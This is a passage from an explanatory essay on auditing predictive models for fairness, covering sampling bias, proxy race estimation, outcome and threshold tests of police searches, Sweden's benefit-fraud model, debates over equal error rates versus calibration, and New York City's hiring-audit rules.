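One simulation by Pfohl and colleagues included 80 per cent of people with the outcome and 40 per cent of those without it. This doubles the odds of the outcome in the dataset, so people with a true risk of 0.30 appear to have a risk of 0.46 in either group. Another simulation included 80 per cent of people without the outcome, but only 50 per cent of those with it in one group and 25 per cent in the other. People with a true risk of 0.50 then appear to have a risk of 0.38 in the first group and 0.24 in the second. Scores equal to these apparent risks would pass any calibration check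 on the dataset. Pfohl and colleagues could see the error only because they also had 20,000 records from the full population.

Error rates stay the same if people's inclusion in the data depends only on the outcome, as with the surplus of reoffenders in ProPublica's data, but if inclusion depends on covariates, error rates can change while the scores remain correct. An auditor who doesn't know how people got into the records therefore can't tell which figures to trust.

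If the auditor knows each kind of person's chance of being included in the data, they can weight each record by one divided by that chance. When inclusion depends on group and outcome, the auditor can correct the scores with outside figures, such as survey estimates, on how common the outcome is in each group.

### Files that reveal the group

Suppose every younger borrower has a credit history of less than eight years, every older borrower has a longer one, and younger borrowers default more often. A short history might raise anyone's risk, which would be covariate shift. Or young people might be riskier whatever their history, which would be outcome shift. An auditor can't tell which explanation is right from these records, because they include no older borrowers with short histories.

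The risk that a group-blind model tries to learn is an average over the groups:

P(Y=1 | X=x) = Σ P(Y=1 | X=x, A=a) × P(A=a | X=x), summed over the groups a.

When nearly everyone with file x belongs to one group, this average is almost exactly that group's own risk. The best group-blind model then makes nearly the same predictions as a group-aware one. It is calibrated in each group, and controlling for X removes any gap in performance, even if the groups' risks depend on X in completely different ways.

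This explains the exception in the simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, where controlling for X also worked if the groups' covariates barely overlapped. When the groups' averages were 2 standard deviations apart, the best guess of a person's group from the covariate would have been right 84 per cent of the time, and a difference in performance remained. At 4 standard deviations, the guess would have been right 98 per cent of the time, and the difference disappeared. An auditor would then have concluded that there was only covariate shift, although there was also strong outcome shift.

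Medical images may pose the same problem, because a neural network can detect a patient's race from an X-ray. Controlling for everything in the image could then amount to controlling for race.

The lender's auditor needs data on people whose files are unusual for their group, such as older immigrants who have only recently begun to borrow, to separate the explanations. If no such people exist, no sample will settle the question. The auditor can still report what share of each group has counterparts in the other, so readers know how many people the comparison covers.

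### Covariates the auditor cannot see

An auditor often has fewer covariates than the model. Suppose the lender's scores are correct in the original groups, but the auditor's copy of the files lacks the covariate that separates borrowers at 0.30 from those at 0.70. The auditor sees 600 safe borrowers and 400 risky ones in group A, and 200 safe and 800 risky in group B.

If the auditor reweights A to match B on this coarser division, A's false positive rate rises from 3.8 to 9.1 per cent, still far below B's 27.8. The auditor would conclude that differences between the groups' files explain about 5 points of the 24-point gap and suspect the model of causing the rest, although differences between the full files explain the whole gap.

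The auditor therefore needs every input to the model, or at least the scores, to compare calibration curves. A lender that can't release its files could run the auditor's code itself, as Amsterdam did.

### Guessed group membership

Many organisations don't record race, or record it badly. American researchers often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and the racial make-up of their neighbourhood to calculate the probability that they belong to each of six groups. The auditor then counts someone with a 70 per cent chance of being in a group as seven tenths of a member.

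This can badly distort a gap even when the probabilities are accurate on average. Suppose 800 members of A and 200 of B live in the north of a city, 200 members of A and 800 of B live in the south, and each group has the same mix of risks in both places. The auditor counts every northerner as 0.8 of a member of A and every southerner as 0.8 of a member of B. The true false positive rates are 3.8 and 27.8 per cent, but the auditor estimates 9.7 and 18.1 per cent, which makes the gap nearly two thirds smaller than it is.

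The estimates are wrong because needless calls go mostly to members of B, even within one neighbourhood. Among the repayers whom the lender phoned, the average guessed probability of being in B is 62 per cent, but 83 per cent are in B. Among those it didn't phone, the average guess is 44 per cent, but 34 per cent are in B.

Wastvedt and colleagues show that, in large samples, the bias in a group's error rate depends on these average errors and on the group's true share of the people over whom the rate is calculated. For a false positive rate, those people are everyone without the outcome. The auditor can't calculate the average errors without knowing who is in which group, but can assume a range for each and report the resulting range of error rates.

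Wastvedt and colleagues tried this on a model that predicted which women on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, would be diagnosed with osteoporosis within six months of a fracture. If errors in guessing the women's race were unrelated to the model's errors, some differences in false positive rates between racial groups remained even when the guesses were assumed to have large errors. If the two were perfectly correlated and the guesses were off by 20 per cent, the ranges for all four groups compared overlapped. They think the errors are probably unrelated in this case, because an unusual surname should have little to do with osteoporosis.

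BISG also works much better for some groups than others. Its AUC is between 0.93 and 0.95 for the four largest racial and ethnic groups in the United States, but 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. An auditor could estimate BISG's errors, which it otherwise has to assume, by asking a random sample of people which group they belong to.

### The outcome test

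Sometimes the auditor has no scores or files, only the share of each group that was flagged and the share of those flagged who had the outcome. Researchers have long used such data to look for discrimination by people, especially police officers.

The simplest method, the benchmark test, compares how often officers search drivers from each group. It can mislead because one group may give officers more grounds for suspicion. The economist Gary Becker therefore proposed the outcome test, which compares how often the searches succeed. If searches of Black drivers find drugs or weapons less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence. Applying the outcome test to a classifier means comparing PPVs between groups.

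Infra-marginality also undermines the outcome test. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) imagine that white drivers have either a 1 or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1 or a 50 per cent chance. Officers search anyone with a chance of at least 10 per cent. Their searches succeed 75 per cent of the time for white drivers and 50 per cent for Black drivers, which the outcome test would count as discrimination against Black drivers, even though everyone faces the same threshold. Discrimination in Becker's sense would mean a lower threshold for Black drivers, but the success rate is an average over everyone above the threshold.

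### Estimating the threshold

Simoiu and colleagues designed the threshold test to estimate each group's threshold directly. They assume that an officer judges each driver's chance of carrying contraband and searches when that chance exceeds a threshold, which may depend on the driver's race and the police department. They also assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with its own average and spread for each race in each department.

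That leaves three unknowns for each combination of race and department but only two observations, the search rate and the success rate. With 4 races and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. They reduce the unknowns to 606 by assuming that each average and each spread combines a race effect that is the same in every department with a department effect that is the same for every race. They also use a Bayesian model that pulls the estimates for departments with few stops towards the general pattern.

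They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that succeeded | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The benchmark and outcome tests both pointed to discrimination against Black drivers in 57 departments but gave conflicting results in 42. The threshold test found lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers in nearly every department.

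Raleigh was one of the places where the simpler tests disagreed. Its officers searched 4 per cent of Black drivers and 2 per cent of white drivers, and found contraband in 16 and 13 per cent of those searches. The outcome test therefore indicated discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test estimated search thresholds of 6 per cent for Black drivers and 9 per cent for white drivers. Under its model, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often because more Black drivers had a high chance of carrying contraband. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to end in a search because an officer had seen suspected contraband, which gives this explanation some independent support.

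The results held up when Simoiu and colleagues analysed different years, times of day and ages separately, and when they let thresholds vary randomly from stop to stop. As a check, they replaced race with the day of the week and found little difference in thresholds. But officers might legitimately use a lower threshold when they suspect a more serious offence, and the data didn't include the suspected offence.

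A deeper weakness is that the estimates depend on the assumed curves. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) note that the threshold test, which Goel helped develop, is sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't determine its answer.

### When two weak tests agree

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler method, the robust outcome test, which combines the benchmark and outcome tests. If officers search one group more often and their searches of that group succeed less often, the test indicates that the group faces a lower threshold. If only one of these is true, the result is inconclusive.

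The test is guaranteed to be right if the groups' risk distributions have the monotone likelihood ratio property, which Camp also assumed. By Camp's theorem, officers who applied one threshold to both groups would search the group with the higher base rate at least as often as the other group, and at least as successfully. Suppose they search B more often than A but less successfully. If B has the lower base rate, an equal or higher threshold for B would lead them to search B no more often than A. If B has the higher base rate, such a threshold would make searches of B at least as successful as searches of A. Either result would contradict the supposition, so B's threshold must be lower, and the auditor doesn't need to know which group has the higher base rate.

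The property can fail when risk is much easier to judge in one group than in the other. In Gaebler and Goel's example, a lender approves everyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying. It lends to 50 per cent of the first group, where 62 per cent of loans are repaid, and to 38 per cent of the second, where 67 per cent are repaid. The test would wrongly find a stricter standard for the second group, whose risks are more spread out.

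Camp noted that the property had been found to hold approximately in several kinds of real data. In simulations based on these data, the test was almost always right when it was conclusive, but it was inconclusive more often when base rates differed widely.

They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test would have indicated discrimination against white people relative to Black people in about a third of the agencies.

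An auditor can use the same test on a classifier. When the lender's model mis-scored B, it flagged 40 per cent of B with a PPV of 40 per cent, and 10 per cent of A with a PPV of 70 per cent. The test correctly indicates a lower threshold for B, because the lender phones borrowers at 0.30 only in that group. When the scores are correct and the groups have different risks, the PPVs are equal and the test is correctly inconclusive.

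The test is also inconclusive for the bank that scores by postcode. Calibration curves and controlling for X failed to detect that bank's discrimination too. The test does not measure how large the discrimination is, and like any other test, it can give wrong results when outcomes are recorded incorrectly.

### Sweden's random sample

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency began using machine learning in 2013 to select benefit claims for investigation. One of its models scored parents who claimed temporary parental allowance, which pays people who stay home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes how reporters obtained records of 6,129 investigations from 2017. The agency refused to release the records, but its supervisory authority, the ISF, also had them and released them.

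The model had selected 5,082 of these cases, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The reporters could not have estimated false positive and false negative rates from the selected cases alone. They used the random cases to estimate how many of the 977,730 applicants belonged to each group and how many had made mistakes. They then subtracted the mistakes found among the selected cases to estimate how many the model had missed.

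The table compares groups by ratio. For example, the model selected women 1.5 times as often as men.

| Comparison | Selected | Wrongly selected, among people without mistakes | Mistakes found, among people selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign / Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree / degree | Over 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below / above median | 2.97 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

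The result for women is the strongest evidence of a fault. The model selected women more often than men, and investigators found mistakes less often among the women it selected than among the men. By Gaebler and Goel's test, women therefore faced a lower threshold than men, provided that the likelihood ratios were regular. In the random sample, women also made no more mistakes than men.

But that sample contained only about 460 men and 587 women. If a fifth of each group had made mistakes, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 5 percentage points. An earlier experiment supports the finding. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007) estimated that 19 per cent of women's use of the benefit was excessive, compared with 28 per cent of men's.

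The robust outcome test is inconclusive for the other three comparisons because the group the model selected more often also had more mistakes per selected case. As in Amsterdam, the cause could be correct scores, a biased model or stricter investigators. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) reports signs of ethnic discrimination in many agencies' decisions, including decisions about checks, so we can't assume the outcome records are neutral.

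Lighthouse Reports also applied a measure called equal burden, which requires a group's share of the people selected to match its share of the people who make mistakes. The model selected four groups more often, and it failed this measure for all four. But our lender's correct scores would fail it too, since group B makes up 68 per cent of defaulters and 83 per cent of the people phoned.

The outcome was also open to question, because the records showed whether an application contained a mistake, not whether the parent had meant to cheat. Yet high-scoring applicants went to investigators who looked for intent. In its estimates of fraud, the agency counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraudulent. Nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes met that threshold, but just over 6 per cent would have met a threshold of four days.

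### What the agency disputed

The ISF had analysed the same records in 2018 and concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". The agency rejected this, saying it was unclear whether the ISF had used accepted tests. It later designed a procedure of its own, in two steps:

1. Compare each group's share of the random sample with its share of the people selected. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points.
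2. For groups that fail, compare their share of the people selected with their share of the mistakes found. A difference of more than 10 points is a failure, and the agency's lawyers then decide whether it can use the model anyway.

When the reporters ran the 2017 data through this procedure, only people with degrees failed the first step and every group passed the second, so the model would have needed no changes. Lighthouse Reports calculated that the first step would allow the model to select nearly four times as many women as men.

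The agency did not dispute the reporters' figures or methods. It argued that a wrongful selection is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It refused to reveal the model's inputs or newer results, saying fraudsters could use them.

Without the model's inputs or scores, nobody outside the agency could check its calibration, control for X or build a benchmark. The records also came in a separate file for each characteristic, with no way to link them, so the reporters couldn't examine combinations such as women with a foreign background. They could show that the error rates differed, but not how the model had produced the differences.

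A regulator with the power to demand information might have found out. In June 2025, Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into whether the agency was handling personal data lawfully. Its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cited an article by Lighthouse Reports as one reason for the inquiry.

The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. It told Computer Weekly that it had stopped in order to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI regulation (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*). It had no plans to bring the model back, because employers now sent it absence data, which it expected to be fairly accurate. IMY closed the case on 18 November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful, because the processing it had meant to examine had ended (*Beslut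 efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

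## Is a gap caused by covariate shift unfair, and should it be removed?

Suppose an auditor manages to establish that the lender's scores are right for everyone in the original groups. The false positive rate is still 3.8 per cent in group A and 27.8 per cent in group B, because more of B's borrowers are high-risk. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether this is unfair to the borrowers in B who repay. The lender needs an answer because it can close the gap only by learning more about its borrowers, treating people with the same risk differently, or phoning everyone or no one.

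### Equal treatment at equal risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treat people with similar risks alike, whatever their group. The threshold follows from the harm that each mistake does. If a needless call does harm c and a missed default does harm m, then phoning someone with risk r has an expected harm of (1 − r) × c, and not phoning has an expected harm of r × m. The lender should therefore phone when

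r ≥ c ÷ (c + m).

The lender's threshold of 0.40 is right if, for example, a needless call does 2 units of harm and a missed default does 3. If these harms are the same for every borrower, no other rule based on the same scores does less total harm. On this view, an error-rate gap mostly reflects the shapes of the groups' risk distributions and is weak evidence of how good the decisions are.

Suppose society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which makes 25 per cent risk the right threshold for detention. Corbett-Davies and Goel find that the best way to equalize false positive rates in Broward County is then to detain white defendants whose risk is above 17 per cent and Black defendants whose risk is above 31 per cent. (The paper prints these two figures the wrong way round, as its discussion makes clear.) Courts would jail some white defendants below the 25 per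 cent threshold and release some Black defendants above it. If violent crime mostly happens within communities, Black residents would bear most of the harm from these releases.

This argument depends on whose harms are counted in setting the threshold. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests and treat bias as a departure from profit maximization. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel partly agree. They allow that different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and that separate thresholds might be right if detention did more harm to one group. But these reasons concern the effects of decisions, and an error-rate gap alone is not such a reason.

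### Does a wrongly flagged repayer have a complaint?

A repayer in B who receives a needless call might complain that they faced seven times the risk of a repayer in A. But Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that the false positive rate does not measure anyone's risk of such a call.

Long imagines a teacher who gives essays an A or a B, and whose Bs are correct 80 per cent of the time. One class has 20 students who deserve an A and 10 who deserve a B, and the teacher gives 10 Bs, 2 of them wrongly. The other class has 10 students who deserve an A and 20 who deserve a B, and the teacher gives 20 Bs, 4 of them wrongly. Of the students who deserve an A, 10 per cent get a B in the stronger class and 40 per cent in the weaker one. A student in the weaker class can complain about a wrong mark, but has no reason to wish to be in the other class, because the teacher would have marked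 the same essay by the same standard there.

Long then supposes that the teacher marks the stronger class more harshly and gives it 12 Bs, 3 of them wrongly. The stronger class's false positive rate is now 15 per cent, still well below the weaker class's 40 per cent, yet a student would do better to stay in the weaker class. Long concludes that a higher false positive rate gives nobody a reason to prefer another group, so it cannot by itself make a procedure unfair to a group.

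Defenders of equal error rates start from facts about the borrower rather than what the lender knows. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari hold that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. If repaying a loan is what entitles someone to be left alone, repayers in A and B are equally entitled to it but have very different chances of getting it. Long answers that equal odds would be fair if the lender knew who would repay and had to bother some of them anyway, since it could then draw lots. But the lender doesn't know who will repay, and can equalize the odds only by applying different thresholds to the two groups.

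The disagreement is therefore about whether facts hidden from the decision-maker can make a procedure unfair. If they can, the lender wrongs the people in group B who would repay, even though it can't identify them. But changing the threshold wouldn't help the lender identify them either, so the complaint is a better argument for gathering more information than for equalizing error rates.

Long also imagines a high COMPAS score bringing a cash payment instead of detention. Equalizing false positive rates would then mean holding Black defendants to a stricter standard, so fewer of them would get the money. This is a good argument against requiring parity everywhere, but someone could still require it only where being flagged harms people.

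### Coins and people

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) tests eleven proposed criteria on a case with no apparent unfairness. Each person gets a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor uses the label as the score and predicts heads if it is above one half. Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads in proportion to their labelled chances, each room has 10 heads, but the false positive rate is 30 per cent in Room A and 40 per cent in Room B, and the false negative rate is 10 per cent in Room A and 40 per cent in Room B.

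The predictor ignores the rooms and nobody could improve on it, but it violates every criterion except calibration within each room. Hedden concludes that none of the violated criteria is necessary for fairness, although a violation may be evidence of unfairness.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) presents a reply by Viganò, Hertweck and others that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. One difference is that a coin's label tells us its exact chance of heads, while a fuller file might show that a borrower with a risk of 0.70 is much safer. Hedden's example still proves that a fair predictor can have unequal error rates, but it doesn't show that a lender who could easily have learned more has been fair.

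### Error ratios

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends paying attention to errors because the right action depends on how harmful a mistake would be as well as on the evidence. In Hellman's example, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house. The baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, but the disease is fatal without early treatment.

A legal maxim holds that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that followed this maxim only for white defendants would discriminate. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. In ProPublica's counts, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, as if courts worried more about releasing a dangerous defendant than about jailing a harmless one when the defendant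 was Black, and the reverse when the defendant was white.

Hellman concedes that this appearance can mislead, because the ratio also covers people for whom the evidence is stronger or weaker. In the lender's case, the ratio is 0.06 in A and 1.16 in B, although the lender weighs the two kinds of mistake the same way in both groups. Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, and therefore to check whether the data are accurate and whether earlier injustice produced the differences. This is a sound use of the ratio if the auditor does those checks.

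### Injustice and the choice of covariates

B's borrowers might have larger debts because employers or earlier lenders discriminated against them. The *Algorithmic Fairness* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hellman's later argument that decisions based on accurate data can compound such injustice by carrying its effects into another part of life. This gives the lender a moral reason not to act on the data, though other reasons may outweigh it.

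Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination helped produce the differences in reoffending rates, but deny that this makes the risk estimates wrong or that altering them would improve policy. This is a good argument against altering scores, because a borrower whom discrimination has made likely to default is still likely to default, and lowering their risk score doesn't reduce their debts. But the argument doesn't excuse the lender from considering how its decisions affect people who are already worse off.

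The principle of equal treatment at equal risk also leaves open which covariates define the risk. Two borrowers with the same risk based on their postcode can have very different risks based on their whole files. The encyclopedia entry describes Grant's idea of "evidentiary unfairness", in which poor people who would repay a loan struggle to prove it because their circumstances count against them. It also reports Lazar and Stone's view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Corbett-Davies and Goel would agree that the lender should use all the information it has. The remaining dispute is over how much effort the lender should make to find out more.

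A more radical objection is that groups cannot be separated from their covariates at all. According to the entry, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that in some societies being steered towards mathematics is part of being male, so a model that uses people's degree subjects is not blind to sex. If they are right, an auditor who attributes a gap to covariates has not shown that it is unrelated to the group.

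### Is calibration a requirement of fairness?

Long argues that calibration is required when mistakes harm everyone equally. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80 per cent chance of rearrest for white defendants but 60 per cent for Black defendants. If a judge detains everyone who scores 8, Black defendants with that score are twice as likely as white ones to be detained needlessly. The judge might as well have openly set a lower threshold for them. Hedden gives a similar reason, that anyone who uses a score with different meanings in two groups treats people differently because of their group.

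Hellman replies that calibration tells us what to believe and bears only indirectly on how to treat people. If an exam measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's, we can't tell who has been wronged until we know whether it marks men too high or too low. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, ask whether miscalibration makes one group worse off in expectation. They argue that it does for a recommendation system, but not in a case where a decision-maker's uncalibrated scores give both groups equal error rates. They conclude that calibration is a fairness requirement only in some settings.

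According to the encyclopedia entry, Hu argues that an imperfectly accurate score that is calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white people, will be miscalibrated for some other group. Such a score therefore does not mean the same thing for everyone. Multicalibration reduces this problem without removing it. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) proposes a condition called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies it, but unlike calibration, it can hold together with equalized odds in nontrivial cases.

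For a lender with a single threshold, Long's argument is the most persuasive, because any error in one group's scores has the same effect as giving that group a different threshold. The argument supports calibration as a safeguard against unequal standards, but the example of the bank that scored by postcode shows that calibration guarantees little.

### What equal error rates would cost

The lender could equalize the false positive rates by phoning about 267 more people in A, all with a risk of 0.30. This would add about 187 needless calls in A without preventing any in B. Or it could stop phoning about 431 of B's 500 borrowers at 0.70. It would then miss about 302 more defaulters, all in B. If the calls help people avoid default, B, the group with the complaint, would lose the most.

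The table compares these options with two others. Harm is 2 units for each needless call and 3 for each missed default.

| Rule | FPR, A | FPR, B | FNR, A | FNR, B | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.40 | 3.8% | 27.8% | 68.2% | 23.9% | 1,140 |
| Phone 267 more people in A | 27.8% | 27.8% | 31.8% | 23.9% | 1,273 |
| Phone 431 fewer people in B | 3.8% | 3.8% | 68.2% | 89.5% | 1,786 |
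| Equalized odds | 30.8% | 30.8% | 27.3% | 27.3% | 1,369 |
| Equal default rates among people phoned, and among the rest | 7.7% | 55.6% | 62.3% | 9.9% | 1,269 |

The equalized-odds row uses the method that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. It adjusts the decisions of a finished model by giving each group its own threshold and, where necessary, choosing at random among people with the same score. The least harmful way for this lender to equalize the error rates is to phone everyone in A who scores 0.30 or above and, in B, 461 of the 500 borrowers at 0.70 and 40 of the 300 at 0.30.

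B has higher error rates of both kinds than it did with one threshold. At a false positive rate of 30.8 per cent, the lender can't get A's false negative rate below 27.3 per cent, so it has to raise B's error rates to match. It does this by not phoning 39 high-risk borrowers in B and phoning 40 safer ones.

Random choices can also serve other goals, such as a strict form of predictive parity in which the people flagged have the same outcome rate in every group, and so do the people not flagged. The lender's single threshold violates this condition, because among people the lender doesn't phone, 16.7 per cent default in A and 22 per cent in B. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, give an algorithm for finding the best randomized rule that meets the condition. Here, under that rule, the lender phones everyone at 0.70, and at 0.30 it phones 43 of A's 300 borrowers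 and 214 of B's 300. Among people phoned, 58 per cent default in both groups, and among the rest, 16 per cent do. But B's false positive rate doubles, and a borrower at 0.30 is five times as likely to get a call in B as in A.

Separate thresholds make more sense when the same mistake harms one group more. Long suggests that pretrial detention may be worse for Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for them. Long also allows that each needless detention may do more harm in a community where many people suffer one. In both of these cases, evidence about the harm would justify the different threshold. The lender should stop phoning B's borrowers at 0.70 only if a needless call does more than 7 units of harm in B, 3.5 times the harm it does in A. Even then, the lender would have no reason to choose the exact threshold that makes the error rates equal.

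### More information

Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, proposes gathering better data about the group with the worse average outcome, and calls this "affirmative information". In Reich's model of lending, a is a person's ability to repay, μ is the group's average ability and γ is the share of the variation in ability that the data capture. The average score of people with ability a is then

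γ × a + (1 − γ) × μ.

Able borrowers' scores are closer to their group's average when the data capture less, which means a lower γ. If two groups' averages differ by 10 points, equally able borrowers from the two groups score 5 points apart on average when γ is 0.5 in both groups, and 1 point apart when it is 0.9.

Reich also proves that, when predictions are imperfect, repayers in both groups can get loans at the same rate only if one of two conditions holds. Either the group with the lower repayment rate receives a larger share of the approvals than its share of the repayers, or the lender's decisions are more accurate for that group than for the other.

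Suppose our lender obtains bank statements that split B's 500 borrowers at 0.70 into 400 at 0.85 and 100 at 0.10. The lender then stops phoning the 100, and B's false positive rate falls from 27.8 to 11.1 per cent. Suppose instead that the statements split B's 300 borrowers at 0.30 into 100 at 0.70 and 200 at 0.10. The lender then phones 100 more people, and B's false positive rate rises from 27.8 to 33.3 per cent. In both cases, the harm from mistakes about B falls from 630 to 480 units. A lender that judged new data by the error-rate gap would keep one set of statements and reject the other, although they are equally useful.

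Collecting better information is therefore a good response to a gap caused by covariate shift, but it does not reliably shrink the gap. Members of the group it is meant to help may also have to hand over private records that others are not asked for.

### Changing what a flag leads to

Hedden points out that the best response to an unfair result may be to change something other than the algorithm. A city worried that a congestion charge will hurt poor drivers can keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners. Similarly, the lender can keep its scores and change the call.

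Suppose the lender calls to offer people a payment holiday instead of warning them about their credit records, which reduces the harm of a needless call from 2 units to 0.6. The best threshold falls to one in six, so the lender also phones everyone with a score of 0.30. The gap in false positive rates widens from 23.9 to 35.9 percentage points, but total harm falls from 1,140 to 600 units. The group with reason to complain may also change, because a call is now mostly a benefit and the people who lose out are defaulters who don't get one. They make up 27.3 per cent of defaulters in A and 4.3 per cent in B.

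This remedy suits covariate shift well because it helps the people wrongly flagged without requiring the lender to identify them. It fails if the flag is more harmful than its designers believe. For example, the parents whom Sweden's Social Insurance Agency wrongly selected still had to go through an investigation. Long also warns that other people may notice a group's high false positive rate and draw harmful conclusions about its members.

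### When the scores are wrong

The lender can often reduce a gap caused by biased estimation without these sacrifices. In the postcode example, correcting the model's scores would lower B's false positive rate from 30.8 to 3.8 per cent, and the harm from mistakes about B from 660 to 510 units, without changing any decision about A.

A separate threshold for B would hide the model's fault without correcting it. The model gives the same score to B's 100 borrowers at 0.70 and its 300 at 0.30, so the lender could match A's false positive rate only by phoning 50 of these 400 people at random. It would reach 20 defaulters in B, compared with 70 if the scores were correct. The harm would stay at 660 units. An auditor who looked only at false positive rates could not tell whether the lender had corrected the scores or just used a separate threshold.

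Sometimes the right correction is to add group membership as an input. Hellman gives the example of unstable housing, which might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. A model that knows a defendant's race can use housing only where it is informative. But a correction doesn't always favour the group that prompted it. If B's scores were too low, accurate ones will lead to more calls. And if staff have wrongly recorded B's repayers as defaulters, retraining on the same records will repeat the mistake.

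The lender should therefore find the cause before it chooses a remedy. Amsterdam's developers reweighted their training data to close a gap without establishing why it existed, and in the pilot the gap reversed. Where a gap has both causes, it makes sense to correct the scores first. When the lender's model merged borrowers at 0.30 with those at 0.70, correct scores would have closed a third of the gap. The lender would then need to decide whether to gather more information, change the call or accept the remaining gap.

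## What do audit rules measure, and what should an audit report?

Laws that make companies check their models rarely require anyone to look for the cause of a disparity. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes evaluations meant to show that a disparity exists from those meant to uncover its causes. The best-known audit law, New York City's, requires only the first kind.

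### New York City's impact ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

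The calculation appears in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor finds the share of applicants whom the tool selected in each category of sex, in each category of race or ethnicity, and in each combination of the two. Then

impact ratio = selection rate of a category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category.

In one of the rule's examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample.

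None of this requires data on how well anyone later did the job, so the audit can't include error rates or calibration. Suppose the lender had to report an impact ratio, with not getting a call as the favourable result. If its scores are correct and the groups have different risks, 90 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B get no call, and the ratio is 0.56. If the groups have the same risks but the model misjudges B, the figures are 90 and 60 per cent and the ratio is 0.67, so the faulty model gets the better result.

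The median can also be far from the employer's actual cutoff. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 80 of them are men, women are interviewed at a quarter of the rate of men.

Auditors may combine records from several employers, even if the employers were filling different kinds of job, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Suppose one employer selects 60 per cent of applicants from both group A and group B, and another selects 20 per cent from both. If 800 of group A's 1,000 applicants apply to the first employer and 800 of group B's 1,000 apply to the second, the pooled selection rates are 52 and 28 per cent, and group B's impact ratio is 0.54. Pooling can also hide disparities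 if one employer favours group A and another favours group B.

The same guidance forbids auditors from inferring anyone's race or sex. This avoids the distortions that surname-based guesses cause, but the calculation then excludes people whose group is unknown, and the auditor only has to report how many there were. The law also doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

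In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts. The department has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but an auditor who follows the formula won't learn whether a tool's scores are right.

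### Is the disparity justified?

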